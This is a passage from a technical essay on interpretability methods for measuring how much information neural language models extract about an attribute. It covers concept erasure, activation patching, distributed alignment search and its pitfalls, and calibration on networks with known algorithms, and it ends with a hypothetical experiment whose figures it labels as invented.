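Removal can also make the model's use of an attribute look smaller than it is. In the two-noun example, LEACE prevents only linear readouts scored by cross-entropy from recovering A. The edited coordinate is 0.2 or −0.2 when A and B agree and 1.8 or −1.8 when they differ, so a network with one hidden layer can recover A exactly. Even a threshold at zero gets A right 90% of the time. The theorem allows this because it covers only convex losses, and accuracy isn't one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes the same limit for scores that measure how well a readout ranks examples.

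This matters for the output layer as well as for nonlinear components. A model that picks the highest-scoring word applies a threshold, so its choice can carry information about A even after LEACE has reduced the linear V-information to zero.

Later layers can also turn the surviving information back into a linear form. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers above. With the words visible, removing it from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points, while removing it from later layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. If an early edit has little effect on the final output, this may therefore only mean that later layers rebuilt the information.

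Other positions may hold copies too. In Lasri and colleagues' study, a probe could recover nearly all the information about number at the verb's position by layer 7, yet removing it there did little harm until layer 9, presumably because the next layers copied it again from other positions. When they blocked attention instead of editing vectors, preventing the verb's position from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by about 10 points, while preventing every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information evidently reached the verb through other words, so removing it from only one of these routes would miss most of the effect.

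Belrose and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer and position, which prevents linear copies from reappearing but adds damage each time. In some models, their early attempts made the vectors grow until the output failed, so they had to blend LEACE with an edit that can't lengthen vectors.

### Completeness and selectivity

An ideal edit would be complete, leaving no trace of A, and selective, leaving everything else as it was. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turn these requirements into scores between 0 and 1. They train separate probes and compare the probes' predictions before and after the edit. Completeness is high if the prediction of A ends up where the experimenter intended. Selectivity is high if the predictions of other attributes stay put:

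selectivity = 1 − (change in the prediction) / (largest possible change)

The change is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probe's probabilities before and after the edit. Suppose a probe for tense gives 90% to the past before an edit to grammatical number and 60% after it. The change is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. If completeness is 0.95, reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.78. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its reliability is correctly 0. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these scores to edits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

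Edits that score higher on completeness tend to score lower on selectivity. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that more powerful, nonlinear edits may be more complete but may also cause more collateral damage, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in behavior. If A and B are correlated in the text, removing A completely also removes some information about B, because a vector that keeps all the information about B also keeps some about A.

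The scores also depend on which family of probes checked that the edit was complete and which attributes someone thought to check for damage. Elazar and colleagues tried to test selectivity without listing attributes by giving the true labels back to the edited model and retraining its output layer. Accuracy at predicting words recovered from 12% to 93% for fine part of speech but only from 7% to 74% for syntactic relations, so the edit for syntactic relations had removed more than the labels could replace. A retrained output layer may also find other ways to identify the words, so recovery is weaker evidence about selectivity than a failure to recover.

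### A rise in loss is not a number of bits about A

Even a perfectly complete and selective edit wouldn't give the extracted information. Write T for the correct next word, and suppose that R amounts to the edited vector R′ together with A. If the later layers made the best possible use of whatever they received, removing A would raise the loss by

H(T | R′) − H(T | R) = I(A; T | R′)

The rise in loss after removing information about a property A measures how much A helps to predict the next word, not how much the model extracts about A. Suppose a model extracts the full bit about whether the subject is singular or plural at every word, but only one word in twenty is a verb whose form depends on it. Removing that information raises the loss by one bit at those verbs and by nothing elsewhere, so the average loss rises by only 0.05 bits per word, even though the model extracted one bit at every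 word.

The average can hide such differences between words. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from BERT with the target words masked, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves few candidates, whereas thousands of words are nouns. A model could therefore extract the same number of bits about part of speech in both cases and still lose far more accuracy on determiners when that information is removed.

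In practice, the later layers don't adapt to the edit, and their errors add to the loss. Pythia-12B's loss after LEACE was 3.20 bits per byte, compared with 2.66 from token frequencies alone. Missing information can't explain the 0.54-bit difference, because a model with no information about the context could still reach 2.66 by predicting from those frequencies. That part of the increase must come from later layers incorrectly processing vectors unlike any in training. Retraining those layers after the edit would remove this part of the loss, but the result would describe what a different set of weights can do without A.

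## What does replacing the information show?

A replacement intervention edits R to carry a different value of A, then runs the rest of the model. If the edit turns a singular subject into a plural one and the model switches from "is" to "are", the later layers respond to what the edit changed. The experimenter can check whether the output follows the value she wrote, instead of only whether it gets worse, as with a removal, so she can express the result in bits about A.

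### Pushing a vector across a probe's boundary

The simplest replacements need only a trained probe. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb lies outside the clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT uses the boundary, editing its representation to mark the missing word as inside the clause should make "are" more likely.

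They used INLP to train eight linear classifiers that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside. Each classifier has a direction w of length one, and the eight directions are perpendicular. Removal would keep only N, the part of R that lies along none of them. Replacement instead makes all eight classifiers agree:

R⁺ = N + α Σ |wᵀR| w

R⁻ = N − α Σ |wᵀR| w

R⁺ marks the word as inside the clause and R⁻ marks it as outside. The constant α sets the strength of the edit, and Ravfogel and colleagues set it to 4. If R has −0.5 along one of the directions, one edit changes it to 2 and the other to −2, so even the edit that keeps the original sign quadruples the magnitude.

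In sentences where the two nouns differ in number, BERT gave the wrong verb form an average probability of about 8%. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised this by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Marking the verb as outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but it was already low. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the reduction reached 16 points. Edits along random directions had small effects that didn't fit the predictions. The classifiers detected the boundary accurately in every layer, but the edits had the expected effect only in the middle layers.

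A probe with hidden layers has no single direction to flip. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, therefore applied gradient descent to the vectors themselves. They froze the probe, chose the parse it should report, and repeatedly changed R to reduce the probe's loss:

R ← R − η ∇L(probe(R), chosen parse)

Here η is a small step size. The test sentences had two valid parses. For example, "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" takes "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause and "were" if "the boy and the dog" belong together. Edits based on a probe for the distance between words in the parse tree shifted BERT's choice of verb in the predicted direction. Edits based on a probe for each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect, although that probe also predicted syntax well. In a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions, neither probe's edits had a consistent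 effect.

### When the probe finds a spare copy

An edit can fail to change the output because the model doesn't use the attribute, or because the probe and the model read different copies of it. Suppose R contains two copies of the same information, and the model reads the first while the probe reads the second. An edit guided by the probe changes only the second copy, so the output stays the same.

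Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for such duplication in BERT. They split each word's 768 numbers into two halves and estimated how much information each half carries about the word's depth in the syntax tree, in nats:

| Model | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
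| Fine-tuned for question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuned for inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Each half of the vector carries almost as much information about depth as the whole. The method gives lower bounds, so the figure for the whole vector could be too low. But if the halves of the original BERT's vectors shared no information, the whole would carry at least 4.8 nats (6.9 bits). Depth would then need at least as much entropy as a variable with 121 equally common values, far more than it has in ordinary sentences. Unless the estimates for the halves are much too high, much of the information must be duplicated.

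To make a probe read every copy, Tucker and colleagues randomly blanked some of its inputs during training, a technique called dropout. Because the probe can't rely on one copy, an edit guided by it changes them all. They tested these edits on the question-answering model with prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Edits guided by ordinary depth probes gave noisy results, and those guided by ordinary distance probes had a small effect. Using dropout probes of either kind shifted the answers much more, in the direction the parse predicts. The negative result from 2021 was therefore weak evidence that question-answering models ignore syntax.

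Dropout made the probes better guides to what the model uses but worse at predicting syntax, so a researcher who chose the probe with the best score would have chosen the wrong one for this purpose. In the inference models, even edits made with dropout probes never shifted the predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. However, these models gave the same answer to every prompt in that test, so they may have been too confident for an edit to have a visible effect.

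### Copying from a donor

The experimenter can avoid relying on a probe by copying activations from another input, a method called activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with landmarks. The experimenter runs a model on a donor sentence, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the output of one component. She then runs the model on a base sentence, "The Colosseum is in", but substitutes the saved output. If the model now answers "Paris", the component's output matters for recalling the location.

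The preprint *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The model keeps one vector for each image patch, plus a summary vector, the CLS token, from which such models normally make their prediction. Huang and Chang fine-tuned it on images with one to ten shapes until it was always right. They then compared the results of swapping vectors between images with those of linear probes that predicted the count from a single vector.

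| Vector | Probe accuracy | Effect of copying it from an image with a different count |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle layers | Low but rising | Moves the prediction to the donor's count |
| Shape, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, final layers | Above 90% | Moves the prediction to the donor's count |

The result for shapes in the middle layers is surprising because the donor and base can show the same shape in the same place. In one example, the donor image contained a square and a rectangle, and the base contained only the square. Copying the square's vector from the donor into the base changed the prediction from one to two, so the vector must contain something about the rest of the donor image. The swap didn't always transfer the exact count. When the donor had three shapes and the base had only the rectangle from the donor, copying the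 rectangle's vectors raised the prediction from one to two, but never to three. Huang and Chang report similar patterns across 20 pairs of images.

If the prediction comes from the CLS token, the lack of effect in the final layers is expected, because no part of the model uses the shape vectors after the last layer, even though a probe can still extract the count from them. The CLS token in the middle layers is different, because later layers can still add information from the shapes and correct whatever the swap changed.

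The low probe accuracy in the middle layers is weaker evidence. The probes were tested on ten possible counts, while the swap in the example only required distinguishing one shape from two. The training set had 750 images, each providing one 768-number vector of each type, so the probes may have missed information that was there. Attention can also combine weak evidence from several vectors, whereas each probe used only one.

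### Learning which part to swap

Swapping a whole vector may change many attributes at once. To swap only the part along a direction v of length one, the experimenter changes the base by the difference between the two vectors' components along v:

R′ = R_base + v (vᵀR_donor − vᵀR_base)

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns what to swap. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might implement and uses it to predict the answer after a swap. DAS then freezes the network and trains a rotation of R so that swapping certain rotated coordinates makes the network produce the predicted answers.

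Their example is a small network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get h₁ and h₂, and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. If the base is (0, 1) and the donor is (1, 1), replacing the base's first input with the donor's should change the output to "true".

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
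| Donor | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with the donor's h₁ | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with the donor's first rotated coordinate | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Swapping h₁ fails because both inputs contribute to it. Undoing the rotation gives each input its own coordinate, and the swap then works. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the algorithm's answer. In DAS, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

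Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both pairs equal or both unequal). DAS found coordinates for the two equality relations with 100% interchange accuracy on the swaps used to train the rotation, compared with 73% for the best groups of individual neurons. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge entailment, DAS also found coordinates with 100% accuracy for whether one word entails another. But a second rotation split those coordinates into separate codes for the two words, with up to 98% accuracy, so the part of R that scored perfectly for the entailment relation largely stored the words.

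*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared DAS with simpler ways of finding a direction. It used 29 grammatical tasks with pairs such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Each method had 400 training examples per task. The score for a swap was the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplied the odds of the donor's word against the base's word. The table shows the results for Pythia-6.9B, averaged over tasks and layers, using the most effective word position in each layer.

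| Source of the direction | Effect on the grammatical task | Effect after subtracting the control task |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS multiplied the odds by about 21,000, and the probe's direction multiplied them by about 31. But DAS trains on the model's outputs, so it may force an answer through a mechanism the model wouldn't normally use. In the control task, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct continuations with "dog" and "give", which have nothing to do with the grammar. DAS could often make the model produce those words too, and once the control scores were subtracted, the ordinary probe scored higher than DAS. In this study, a direction trained only to decode an attribute moved the model's output well beyond chance.

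Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for telling two classes apart, barely beat random directions. It depends on estimating how all the coordinates vary together, and 400 examples are too few to do this reliably for vectors with thousands of numbers. A more fundamental problem may be that a good direction for reading A can differ from a good direction for writing A, as in the two-number LEACE example. The reading direction cancels out other variation, while the writing direction points from one class average to the other.

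### From a swap to bits

Experimenters can measure interventional information using donor texts. For each base text, they draw a value of A according to how often each value naturally occurs, pick a random donor text with that value, and copy part of the donor's representation into the base text's.

With natural donors, interventional information has an upper limit. Once the base is fixed, the drawn value of A affects the answer only through the donor's representation, R_d. The data-processing inequality therefore gives, for every base text c,

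I(A; Y | c) ≤ I(A; R_d) = I(A; R)

The equality holds because the experimenter drew both the values and the donors at their natural frequencies, so A and R_d have the same joint distribution as A and R in the data. The limit still holds after averaging over base texts. If she copies only the component along v, the limit becomes I(A; vᵀR), which is much easier to estimate because vᵀR is a single number.

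The limit can be well above the V-information for one component. For the two coin flips, the V-information for a linear output layer is zero. But if a feed-forward block first computes whether the flips match, copying both flips from a donor gives one bit of interventional information.

The effect of an edit that doesn't come from a donor can exceed even the mutual information. Suppose R contains the earlier report that is right nine times in ten and so carries 0.531 bits about A. The report is stored as a coordinate that is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The model answers "yes" with probability 90% when the coordinate is 1 and 10% when it is −1, and its log odds are proportional to the coordinate.

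| Edit | Chance that the answer matches the drawn value | Interventional information, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the report from a natural donor | 82% | 0.32 |
| Write the drawn value as 1 or −1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| Write the drawn value as 4 or −4 | 99.98% | 0.998 |

Writing the value directly removes the report's natural errors, which copying preserves. Writing the value at four times its natural strength also overcomes the model's usual uncertainty. R then contains almost twice as much information about A as it ever does when the model runs normally.

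The limit also depends on how donors are chosen. Arora and colleagues used pairs that are identical except for A, so the donor depends partly on the base text. The limit is then what the donor's representation reveals to someone who already knows the rest of the text, which can be more than it reveals alone. Suppose R records only whether the subject's number matches the number asked about in the question. Random donors transmit nothing about the subject's number, because the questions vary, but donors with the same question as the base text transmit the full bit.

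Effects on the odds need converting before anyone can compare them with a ceiling. Suppose the experimenter writes the original value half the time and the other value half the time, and the model samples one of two words. The number of bits then depends on how confident the model was before the edit:

| Effect of the swap (log odds) | Original odds 9 to 1 | Original odds 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
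| 3.42 | 0.37 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 9.95 | 0.76 bits | 0.94 bits |

These figures use the average effects for Pythia-6.9B, but calculating the actual number of bits would require the probabilities for each sentence. The edits to BERT's clause boundaries allow a rough estimate. At layer 7, marking the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of error from about 8% to 22%. If the opposite edit left it at 8%, the averages imply at least 0.03 bits of information about the boundary. Calculating the information sentence by sentence may give a higher figure, because averaging the probabilities first can only lower the result. The edits were also four times the natural strength, so this estimate doesn't measure what BERT normally extracts.

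### Pathways that are silent in normal running

A natural donor doesn't guarantee that the edited vector is natural, because an edit along one direction combines parts of two vectors. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The output is x, and it comes entirely from h₃. The value of h₁ varies with x but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect it but is zero for every x. If the base is 1 and the donor is 5, swapping the component along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the donor's output even though h₃ is unchanged, because the swap uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂.

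In this network, the swap gives the right amount of extracted information but the wrong location. The amount is also wrong if we cut the connection from h₃. Without the swap, the network then always outputs zero, so it extracts nothing. With the swap, the output equals the donor's x minus the base's x, so if the base is fixed, we can recover the donor's x exactly from the output. The donor limit still holds because h₁ contains that information, but the limit doesn't establish whether the model uses it without the swap.

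Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then names John again as the giver of something and breaks off before the recipient, so the model should continue with "Mary". To do this, the model partly relies on the position of the repeated name, so they swapped representations between sentences with the names in opposite orders. In the table, 0% means that a swap didn't change the model's average preference for the right name, and above 100% means that it reversed the preference.

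| What they swapped | Reduction in the preference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values in the layer 8 feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in those values, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The disconnected part lies in directions that the block's output matrix maps to zero, which make up at least three quarters of the dimensions. Swapping that part alone has no effect, but removing it from the DAS direction eliminates most of the direction's effect. Swapping all the hidden values even strengthens the right answer slightly. A much larger effect from one direction than from the whole component is therefore a useful warning sign. The direction in the residual stream passed further checks, and Makelov and colleagues consider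 it a faithful account of how the model represents the names' positions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion also rules out explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their three-number network depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the hidden layer, the supposedly illusory direction can take the place of h₃. They argue that this objection doesn't apply to their GPT-2 result, because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

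For measuring extraction, the network with the cut connection seems to settle the question, whatever we call the effect, because its normal output carries no information about x. Copying the entire layer at every position would avoid artificial combinations, but the model would then give the donor's answer, and interventional information would reduce to output information. The method adds something beyond output information only when the experimenter swaps part of R, which is also when she needs to check for dormant pathways.

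### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, also permits nonlinear maps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form, in which any learned invertible function can translate R into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without limits on this function, and under fairly mild assumptions, some map can match any network to any algorithm, which makes the test uninformative. They also obtained 100% interchange accuracy on the task with the two names from language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

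An interchange test can give a perfect score for a variable the network never computes. Let R contain two bits, x and y, and let the network output x. Suppose a researcher proposes that the network first computes whether the bits differ, m = x XOR y, and then outputs m XOR y, which always equals x. To test this, she translates R into the pair (m, y), replaces m with a donor's value, and translates back. The edited x is the donor's m XOR the base's y, so the network's output always matches the proposed algorithm's. Interchange accuracy is 100%, and interventional information about m is one bit.

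Linear maps reduce this freedom but don't eliminate it. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise interchange accuracy when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were far wider than the input. Arora and colleagues also found that DAS had effects in a Pythia model before any training. Researchers therefore need to compare DAS results with those from an untrained network and an unrelated control task. They should also test DAS on different swaps from those used to train it.

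Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how a network encodes information. Probes have a similar problem, because an unrestricted decoder finds the same information in every one-to-one representation. As with probes, one remedy is to restrict the maps, allowing only those that the component under study could compute. An attention head computes its keys and queries linearly from R, so a linear direction is a reasonable candidate for what it reads. The XOR of two coordinates is a reasonable candidate only if an earlier component has already computed it.

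## How would one run a test that could settle the matter for one case?

A researcher who wants to measure the gap should first test her methods on networks where she already knows whether the model uses the attribute. She should drop any method that indicates use where there is none or misses use that someone has deliberately built in.

### Networks that don't need the attribute

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) chose training data that made one attribute useless for the task, which was to decide whether one English sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs of sentences with singular subjects (102,452 pairs), so knowing whether a subject was singular or plural couldn't help. They trained others on equally many ordinary pairs, then trained probes to extract the subject's number (singular or plural) from both kinds of network.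 For one type of network, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions, the probe was right 78.9% of the time for the singular-only version and 81.5% for the ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing.

Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.8% and 69.1%. Either way, it made little difference whether number had varied during training.

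The evidence doesn't quite establish that these networks don't use the information probes find in them. The singular-only network had no reason to learn to use number, but Ravichander and colleagues didn't check whether its answers change when a subject becomes plural. Their artificial task is better for calibrating a test. The network had to say whether two strings of a's and b's begin with the same letter, and a random half of the strings also contained a "c" somewhere after the first letter. The network was always right, so its answers carried no information about the c. A probe still detected the c with 90.3% accuracy, so by Fano's inequality the network's representation held at least 0.54 bits of information about it. Any method that finds an effect of the c on this network's answers is therefore wrong.

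### Networks with a known program

To plant a use of information in a model, a researcher can write the model's algorithm herself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates a short program into transformer weights. The compiler gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream.

One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x's. A feed-forward block marks each x, and an attention head averages the marks. If the other letters are a and c, the coordinates that distinguish them stay in the stream to the end, so a linear probe on the last layer can tell a from c perfectly, even though the program treats them alike. Swapping a and c must leave the output unchanged, while swapping the marks before the head averages them must change it, so the same network tests for both kinds of error.

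Compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and their variables never overlap. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms, most of them taken from compiled programs. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the model if swapping a component that belongs to the algorithm did not have the effect it would have in the algorithm, or if swapping any other component made the output wrong. Without the second penalty, components outside the algorithm often affected the output.

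Even with both penalties, whether outside components appear unused depends on the kind of edit. Replacing an outside component's activations with their average did not affect the model, but setting them to zero sometimes did. A researcher should therefore calibrate each method with the kind of edit she plans to use.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare ways of finding the components that matter. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison without known answers had found them about equally good. Part of the difference may come from the test models' unusually small gradients, which handicap methods that depend on gradients. Each model also performs just one task, and its algorithm specifies whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Researchers can use these models to test whether a method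 finds the right head, but not whether it finds the right direction within a vector or the right number of bits.

### A good probe can point in the wrong direction

Two tests from 2026 check directions. The workshop paper *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) uses a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best prediction of the next symbol depends only on the probabilities of those states, which can be calculated exactly. The correct output is therefore also known after an edit that changes the probabilities the model represents.

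An ordinary linear regression probe decoded the probabilities with about one fortieth of the squared error of a ridge regression probe, which penalises large weights. But editing the vectors along the directions each probe had found gave an output error of 0.214 for the ordinary probe and 0.002 for the ridge probe. DAS, which learns its directions from the effects of swaps, also reached 0.002.

The reason is visible in the weight a probe gives to each principal direction of the activations:

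weight = covariance with the attribute / (variance + λ/n)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the attribute, and another has a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.00001. Without a penalty, the probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so it points almost entirely along the second direction, where the activations barely vary. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights are 0.495 and 0.001.

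The other test used Llama-2-7B, an older language model, and people's birth years. Swaps along the ordinary probe's direction were no better than no swap, while swaps along the ridge direction roughly halved the error in the predicted decade. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the intervention. They chose and evaluated it on the same data, so a researcher who follows this advice should make the final measurement on sentences that weren't used to choose the penalty.

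Other recent work plants behavior in language models by fine-tuning. *Pando* (2026) trains models to follow randomly drawn decision trees, so the tree determines exactly which parts of the input should matter. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests four interpretability techniques on 61 models with planted behaviors and finds that the results depend heavily on how the behavior was trained. For one technique, models that had learned a behavior by imitating another model were on average 2.5 times less interpretable than models trained on it directly, although both showed it equally strongly. So although calibration can rule methods out, a method that passes on one kind of test model may still fail on a model whose behavior wasn't planted.

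### What to fix before the first run

Suppose the methods have passed, and the researcher wants to know how much a current left-to-right model extracts about whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She gives the model sentence beginnings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and records whether it assigns a higher probability to "is" or "are". Half of the subjects are plural, so the subject's number carries exactly one bit. The other noun's number varies independently, so the model can't do well by using the nearest noun.

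R is the subject noun's vector after layer 4, and the component is an attention head in layer 5. If the head attends only to the noun, its output is a linear function of that vector, apart from the normalising step. A linear probe is therefore a reasonable match for the head, although the probe misses any information the head conveys by varying how much it attends to the noun.

She also decides in advance what will count as an answer. The 0.10-bit threshold is a convention, and another researcher might choose a different one.

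| Verdict | What the 95% interval must show |
|---|---|
| Tight bound | The model extracts within 0.10 bits of the full bit |
| Loose bound | The model extracts at least 0.10 bits less than the probe, even after allowing for copies of the attribute elsewhere |
| No verdict | Neither of these, or a method fails a control |

The two verdicts use different ceilings because a trained probe tends to score too low. A low score makes the gap look smaller, so she can safely use it to claim that the gap is large. To claim that the gap is small, she measures from one bit, the most that any reader could extract. She can use this limit because the attribute has only two values.

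Removal or replacement alone can mislead, so she accepts their results only when they agree. She also writes down the assumptions behind each method, as *Position* (2026) recommends for causal claims.

### Estimating the ceiling and scoring the readout

All results for this experiment from here on are invented. The researcher trains three sizes of probe on increasing numbers of sentences and tests each on 2,000 others:

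| Training sentences | Linear probe | 64 hidden units | 1,000 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.81 bits | 0.74 bits | 0.66 bits |
| 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 8,000 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 32,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With 500 sentences, the larger probes score worse only because they have more weights to fit. With more sentences, the scores level off at 0.95 bits for all three probe sizes, so the experimenter takes 0.95 bits as the most information a probe can extract.

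The model's output layer turns the last-layer vector just before the verb into probabilities for "is" and "are". The model has no such fixed readout for the noun's vector at layer 4. Suppose the model prefers the right verb in 96% of sentences and always gives its choice 90% of the probability shared by the two verbs. It recovers 0.72 bits, or 0.76 if its confidence is rescaled to match its accuracy. If a linear probe on the same last-layer vector recovers 0.80 bits, the gap at the output layer is 0.08 bits, about half of which comes from miscalibration. This comparison measures only the model's last step, so the researcher needs interventions to find out what happens to the information in the noun's vector.

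### Removing and replacing the number

She first removes number from the noun's vector with LEACE, and accuracy falls from 96% to 56%. Removing random directions leaves accuracy at 96%, so the model evidently depends on something that the LEACE edit removed.

She then replaces the noun's vector with one from a donor sentence. For each test sentence she uses 20 singular and 20 plural donors, all with single-token nouns in the same position. Copying the whole vector avoids having to choose a direction.

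Using only one donor of each kind would make the estimate too high. Suppose the model's verb were equally likely to be singular or plural, whatever the donor. The correct value would be zero bits, but the verbs after one singular and one plural donor would still differ in half of the sentences. Each of those sentences would count as one bit, so the estimate would average 0.5 bits. With 20 donors of each kind, this error shrinks to about 0.02 bits.

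In 80% of the sentences, the verb agrees with every donor. In the other 20%, it stays the same whatever the donor. With number removed, the model should be right half the time in the first group, which contributes 40 percentage points to its accuracy. In the second group it should keep its original verb, which was right in 16 of those 20 percentage points. The total is 56%, which matches the accuracy observed after the removal. If accuracy had stayed at 90%, she would suspect that the removal was incomplete or that the swap had activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

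### Why the answer is 0.80 bits and not 0.53

Singular and plural donors are equally common, so a sentence that always follows the donor transmits one bit, and a sentence that never changes transmits zero. The average is 0.80 bits. But if the researcher pools the verbs from all the sentences before calculating the information, she gets a much lower figure:

| Sentences | Verb after a singular donor | Verb after a plural donor | Information |
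|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | is | are | 1 bit |
| 10% | is | is | 0 |
| 10% | are | are | 0 |
| All pooled | "is" in 90% | "are" in 90% | 0.53 bits |

In the pooled data, the verb matches the donor nine times in ten, because the sentences where the verb never changes match half of the donors by chance. Someone who sees only "are" can't tell whether it came from a responsive sentence or from one where the model always gives "are". Knowing the sentence removes this ambiguity and adds the remaining 0.27 bits. The pooled figure also depends on which verb the model gives in the unresponsive sentences. If it were always "is", the figure would be 0.61 bits, although the model would respond to the donor in just as many sentences.

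The sentence-by-sentence figure is the right one here because the model's later layers always have access to the rest of the sentence. A probe that reads only the noun's vector doesn't, so in general the ceiling should come from a probe that also receives the context. In this case the context could raise the ceiling by at most 0.05 bits, to the attribute's full one bit.

The swaps also show that the probe's score is slightly too low. In the responsive sentences, no donor transmitted the wrong number, so the noun's vector must carry the full bit. A probe that is always right but only 96.6% confident would score 0.95 bits, so slightly too much regularisation could explain the shortfall.

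### All later layers or one head

The 0.80 bits reflect everything that happens after layer 4. When the researcher replaces the noun's vector, every head in layer 5 and every later component that reads the noun receives the new value. The noun's grammatical number can reach the verb through any of them, either directly or through other words. In BERT, Lasri and colleagues found that blocking attention to the subject over several layers affected agreement, but blocking it in any single layer had almost no effect.

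To study one head, she gives the donor's vector to that head alone and lets all the other components read the original. Suppose the verb now flips in only 5% of sentences, or 0.05 bits. The head may extract more than 0.05 bits, because the other heads still pass on the original number and may outweigh its effect.

She can instead train a probe to recover the donor's number from the head's output. If this probe recovers 0.60 bits, the estimated gap is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 bits. Both figures now come from probes, and a poorly trained probe on the head's output makes the gap look too large, so that probe's score must also level off before the head could count as a loose case.

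### Controls and intervals

The controls check that the effect comes from the subject's number and from the model's training:

| Control | Probe's score | Verbs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Donors with the same number as the original subject | – | 0% |
| Same number, but a living thing replaces an object or the reverse | 0.90 bits | 0% |
| Swaps along random directions | – | 0% |
| The same swaps in an untrained model | 0.60 bits | 0% |

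The second row is the unused attribute, which is whether a noun names a living thing or an object. A probe can easily detect this difference, but it shouldn't affect the choice between "is" and "are".

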